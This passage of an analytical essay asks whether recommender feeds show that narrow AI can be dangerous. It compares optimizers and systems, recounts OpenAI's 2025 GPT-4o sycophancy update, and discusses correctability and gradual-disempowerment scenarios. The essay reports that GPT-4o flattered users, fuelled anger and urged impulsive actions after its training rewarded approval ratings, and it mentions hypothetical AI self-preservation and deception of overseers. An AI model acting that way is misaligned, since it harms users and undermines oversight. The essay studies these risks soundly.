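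None of this requires much reasoning, because scale can make up for poor judgment. Suppose the appeal of posts to a particular user follows a bell curve. A friend who judges her taste perfectly but has only ten posts to choose from will, on average, find one that is 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical post. A recommender system might make predictions that correlate only 0.5 with the posts' true appeal, but search all 1,700. Its highest prediction will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, that post's true appeal will average half as much, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is still more than the friend's choice.

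The evidence doesn't show that recommenders are superhuman at persuasion. A ranker can only find persuasive posts that people have written. The evidence doesn't even show that rankers are close to the best possible at holding attention, since the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested may have increased the time people spent on X.

If a simple recommender algorithm got its influence from being placed between billions of people and everything they might read, making it more intelligent may not be the change that matters most. A clever chatbot with a hundred users could have much less effect on society than a crude ranking formula with two billion. This weakens a popular inference, which Russell invited when he asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do, given what a simple one had done.

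### Which thing is the optimizer?

"The algorithm" can refer to the ranking model, the live tests that decide which version of it survives, the company that runs the tests, or the market in which the company competes. Drexler makes a similar distinction for AI development generally, where research, product development and the finished product each have their own measure of success. The lesson about narrow AI depends on which of these does the optimizing:

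| Optimizer | Is it narrow? | What the harm would teach | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | Yes | A narrow system can do harm by pursuing a proxy | Change the objective |
| Live tests | Only the software | A short-sighted model can serve a long-sighted process | Change what the tests measure |
| Company | No | Firms can use narrow AI against their users' interests | Liability and regulation |
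| Market | No | Restraint by one firm may just send users to another | Rules that bind every firm |

Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but one that puts twice as much weight on one category as on another has a preference. By this test, the network that predicted likes and replies at Twitter had no goal, and the preference came in when staff weighted replies more heavily than likes. The network and those weights together are still a narrow system, but people supplied its goal.

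The strong version of Russell's argument has a problem because it requires a single system that is both narrow and able to plan ahead. The ranking model is narrow but is usually optimized only for the next reaction, while the company that plans months ahead isn't narrow. Facebook's notification system may come closest to having both traits, though there is no evidence that it changed what anybody wanted. The weak version avoids this problem because it doesn't require foresight.

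We can partly separate the possible causes of harm by changing one and holding the others fixed. William Brady's experiment on Bluesky kept the recommender's objective without an advertising business, and the posts in the feed still became angrier. Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions shows that the company also matters, because its managers chose how long to keep the objective.

The commercial motive behind recommender systems is older than AI, but AI has made it much easier to act on and its effects harder to observe. Drexler compares seductive AI services to news that goes viral regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health, and neither needs AI. A platform can also be deadly without any ranking, as the killings in India after rumors spread on WhatsApp show. But critics of a tabloid can read the same front page as its customers, whereas a feed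 shows each person a different selection, revises it within minutes, and leaves no copy that outsiders can easily inspect.

### Four narrow systems compared

If narrowness doesn't make a system safe, something else must explain why most narrow systems cause so little alarm. The table compares a feed with three other systems.

| System | Does it act on people? | Does it learn from their reactions? | Does it pursue a proxy? | Does it run at scale? |
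|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed recommender | Yes, it orders what they see | Yes, within minutes or days | Yes, engagement | Yes, for billions |
| Protein-structure predictor | Only through the scientists who use it | No | Hardly, it tries to match measured structures | Yes, for many laboratories |
| Chess engine | Only the person playing it | Usually not | No, winning is the real aim | Yes, on many phones |
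| Credit scorer | Yes, it affects who gets a loan | Yes, over months or years | Yes, recorded repayment | Yes, for much of the population |

All four are narrow, so narrowness can't explain the differences between them, and neither can strength of optimization. A chess engine plays far better than any human, and Bengio and colleagues count it as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. It does no harm because the rules of chess define winning completely and no move it can make has much effect on anyone's life.

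A protein folds the same way whatever the software predicts, and a laboratory can detect a wrong prediction by measuring the structure. Somebody could still use such a tool to help design a toxin. Aguirre worries about this kind of misuse, in which AI gives many people abilities that once required a team of chemists. The table's columns don't cover that risk.

The credit scorer is the system most similar to the feed, and it shows a problem that Bengio and colleagues call self-fulfilling prediction. Their example is an election forecast that influences the result. For credit, suppose a borrower would default with probability 5% at a low interest rate and 9% at a high one. The scorer predicts 9%, the bank charges the high rate, and borrowers like her default 9% of the time. The prediction is accurate, but it has made her worse off. A feed can do the same when it predicts that someone likes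 angry posts, shows her hundreds of them and leaves her with nothing else to click on.

Credit scoring has a slower feedback loop, though. A lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, while a feed can record hundreds of reactions from one person in an evening. Loan applicants also know when a bank has turned them down, whereas users don't know which posts the ranker left out of their feed.

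The comparison suggests that the risk comes from a loop in which a system acts on people, learns from their reactions, and keeps doing whatever raises a score that differs from their interests. The effect grows with the number of people the system reaches. Four hand-picked examples can't prove this, but they suggest examining how a system is used as well as its algorithm. A chess app, for example, could use its engine to choose when to let a player win, and adjust those choices to keep her playing past midnight. The engine would be unchanged, but the app would now have every feature in the feed's row.

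### A general system with the same fault

If the loop creates the risk, a general system with the same loop should be able to fail in the same way. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the update aimed to please users by flattering them, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", or reinforcing negative emotions.

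OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so their ratings made the problem worse.

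The structure is almost the same as a feed's. A thumbs-up records approval, as a like does, and the weights determined how much it counted. Williams and colleagues had already shown in simulation that chatbots trained on such ratings can learn to encourage harmful choices. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

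The live tests also missed the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the favorable results against a few testers' unease. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

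The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that generality doesn't protect a system from the kind of fault seen in recommender feeds. GPT-4o could presumably have explained why flattery is bad for people, but its training still rewarded flattery. The episode doesn't show how much harm resulted, because OpenAI didn't report how many people acted on bad advice. The explanation of what went wrong also comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake.

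People who prefer narrow systems can reasonably reply that the same fault may do more damage in a general system, which has more ways to act on people. A flattering chatbot can discuss a user's marriage, medication and business plan in one evening, while a feed can only choose what she sees. Recommenders show that narrowness isn't sufficient for safety, but they don't rule out that it helps.

### Whether people can correct the fault

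OpenAI started releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version. This took about a day, and the model did nothing to prevent it.

Feeds don't resist correction either, and this is the best reply to anyone who cites them as a preview of AI catastrophe. YouTube demoted borderline videos, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking, and X reduced the weight its ranking gives to a reply. The scenarios that worry Bengio and colleagues involve systems that try to preserve themselves or deceive the people in charge. No recommender shows any sign of this, and mistakes are much less serious when people can undo them.

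But people may not correct a system even when they can. Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight for about three years, roughly 200 times as long as OpenAI's update lasted. Yet the final fix did not measurably reduce activity, and a fix that did reduce engagement would face more opposition.

Harm from a feed's ranking is harder to detect than GPT-4o's flattery, which a user could see in a single conversation and post a screenshot of. Nobody can tell from a single feed that the ranking has raised the share of hostile posts by a few percentage points, and after more than a decade researchers still disagree about what feeds do to people. The speed of a change also affects whether people notice it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if the same increase in flattery had arrived in five small steps, people might have got used to each one before the next.

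Complaints also correct some faults better than others. Suppose a platform has ten equally harmful faults and its users notice six. Once the company fixes those six, complaints stop, but 40% of the harm remains. The remaining faults would fit Drexler's phrase about pleasing the people they harm. Users who enjoy a one-sided feed won't report it, although other people may notice its effect on them.

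Lamerton points out in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* that platforms may have fixed some problems before most researchers began studying them, which would support the view that companies can correct their systems.

Finally, undoing a change to a system doesn't necessarily undo its effects on people. X users keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to, and politicians who learned to attack each other for more reach may not stop when the formula changes. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day because it had kept a copy, but the way people wrote and argued before ranked feeds can't be restored that way.

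### From feeds to stronger systems

A more capable optimizer with the same objective does more harm only if the options that score highest are bad for people. Suppose that one post in every thousand is a trap, which gets more clicks than anything else but is bad for the reader, and that among all other posts the most clickable are also the most useful. A weak system that searches ten posts will find a trap about 1% of the time. A stronger one that searches 1,700 will find at least one trap 82% of the time and put it at the top. Without the traps, the stronger system would be better for everybody.

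Today's recommenders are limited to content that people have already made. Aguirre expects companies to remove this limit by generating addictive content for individual users and adjusting it to their responses. The experiments tested feeds that choose among existing posts, so we can't infer from them how strongly people would react to posts generated for them individually.

In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning improves our ability to get what we can measure faster than our ability to get what we want. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. In his account, the gap widens as such systems take over more decisions, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.

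Feeds are a real example of the first part of Christiano's account, because the survey by Milli and colleagues found a modest gap between the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected and those its users wanted. But nobody has shown that the gap widens as the models improve. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey on successive versions of one platform's ranker and checking whether better predictions of engagement go with lower ratings from users. Christiano also described systems that come to seek influence for its own sake, but feeds provide no evidence for or against this.

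Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the simulation of user tampering, has since argued that AI could cause a catastrophe through accumulated smaller harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such risks as a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a disaster. Polarization and distrust are plausible examples of these disruptions.

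Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast a society recovers from them. Let *d* be the damage added each year and *q* the fraction of existing damage that heals each year:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *q*)*D*ₜ + *d*

If feeds add damage *d* each year and a fraction *q* of the total heals each year, the total levels off at *d*/*q*. If half the damage heals each year, the total never exceeds two years' worth. If only 5% heals, it approaches twenty years' worth, though it takes about 45 years to reach 90% of that. The feed experiments give rough estimates of *d* for individuals. They provide very little evidence about *q*, because hardly anyone has followed participants for long after their feeds returned to normal. Hostility between parties fell in six of the twelve wealthy countries that Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared, so in some places other forces have at least offset whatever hostility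 feeds added.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without human work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, that reason disappears, and the systems may gradually stop serving human interests even if no AI tries to seize power. Each system can also make the others worse, for instance when companies use the money they earn from AI to influence policy.

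Feeds fit one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, the claim that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. They compare future human artists who cater to AI audiences with creators who already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. The political parties that told Facebook they had turned negative after its 2018 ranking change adapted in the same way, if their testimony is accurate. Kulveit and colleagues also say that society develops "antibodies" to new technologies slowly and painfully, which fits the long delay before regulators acted on feeds.

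The claim that live tests and recommenders "have already optimized content to be increasingly addictive" goes further than the evidence. The experiments on digital addiction found that people use social media more than they plan to, but didn't isolate the effect of recommenders.

The central mechanism in their argument is the replacement of people, and feeds aren't yet an example of it. A platform needs people to watch its advertisements, and until recently it needed them to make nearly all of its posts. If enough users left, the company would have to respond, which limits how badly a feed can treat them. That limit can be weak, though, as it was for the students who wanted TikTok gone but wouldn't quit alone.

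*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The history of feeds gives this objection some support, because companies, courts and regulators have interrupted their development several times, usually late and often under pressure. Whether they could do so again would depend partly on how much the platforms still needed human creators and viewers.
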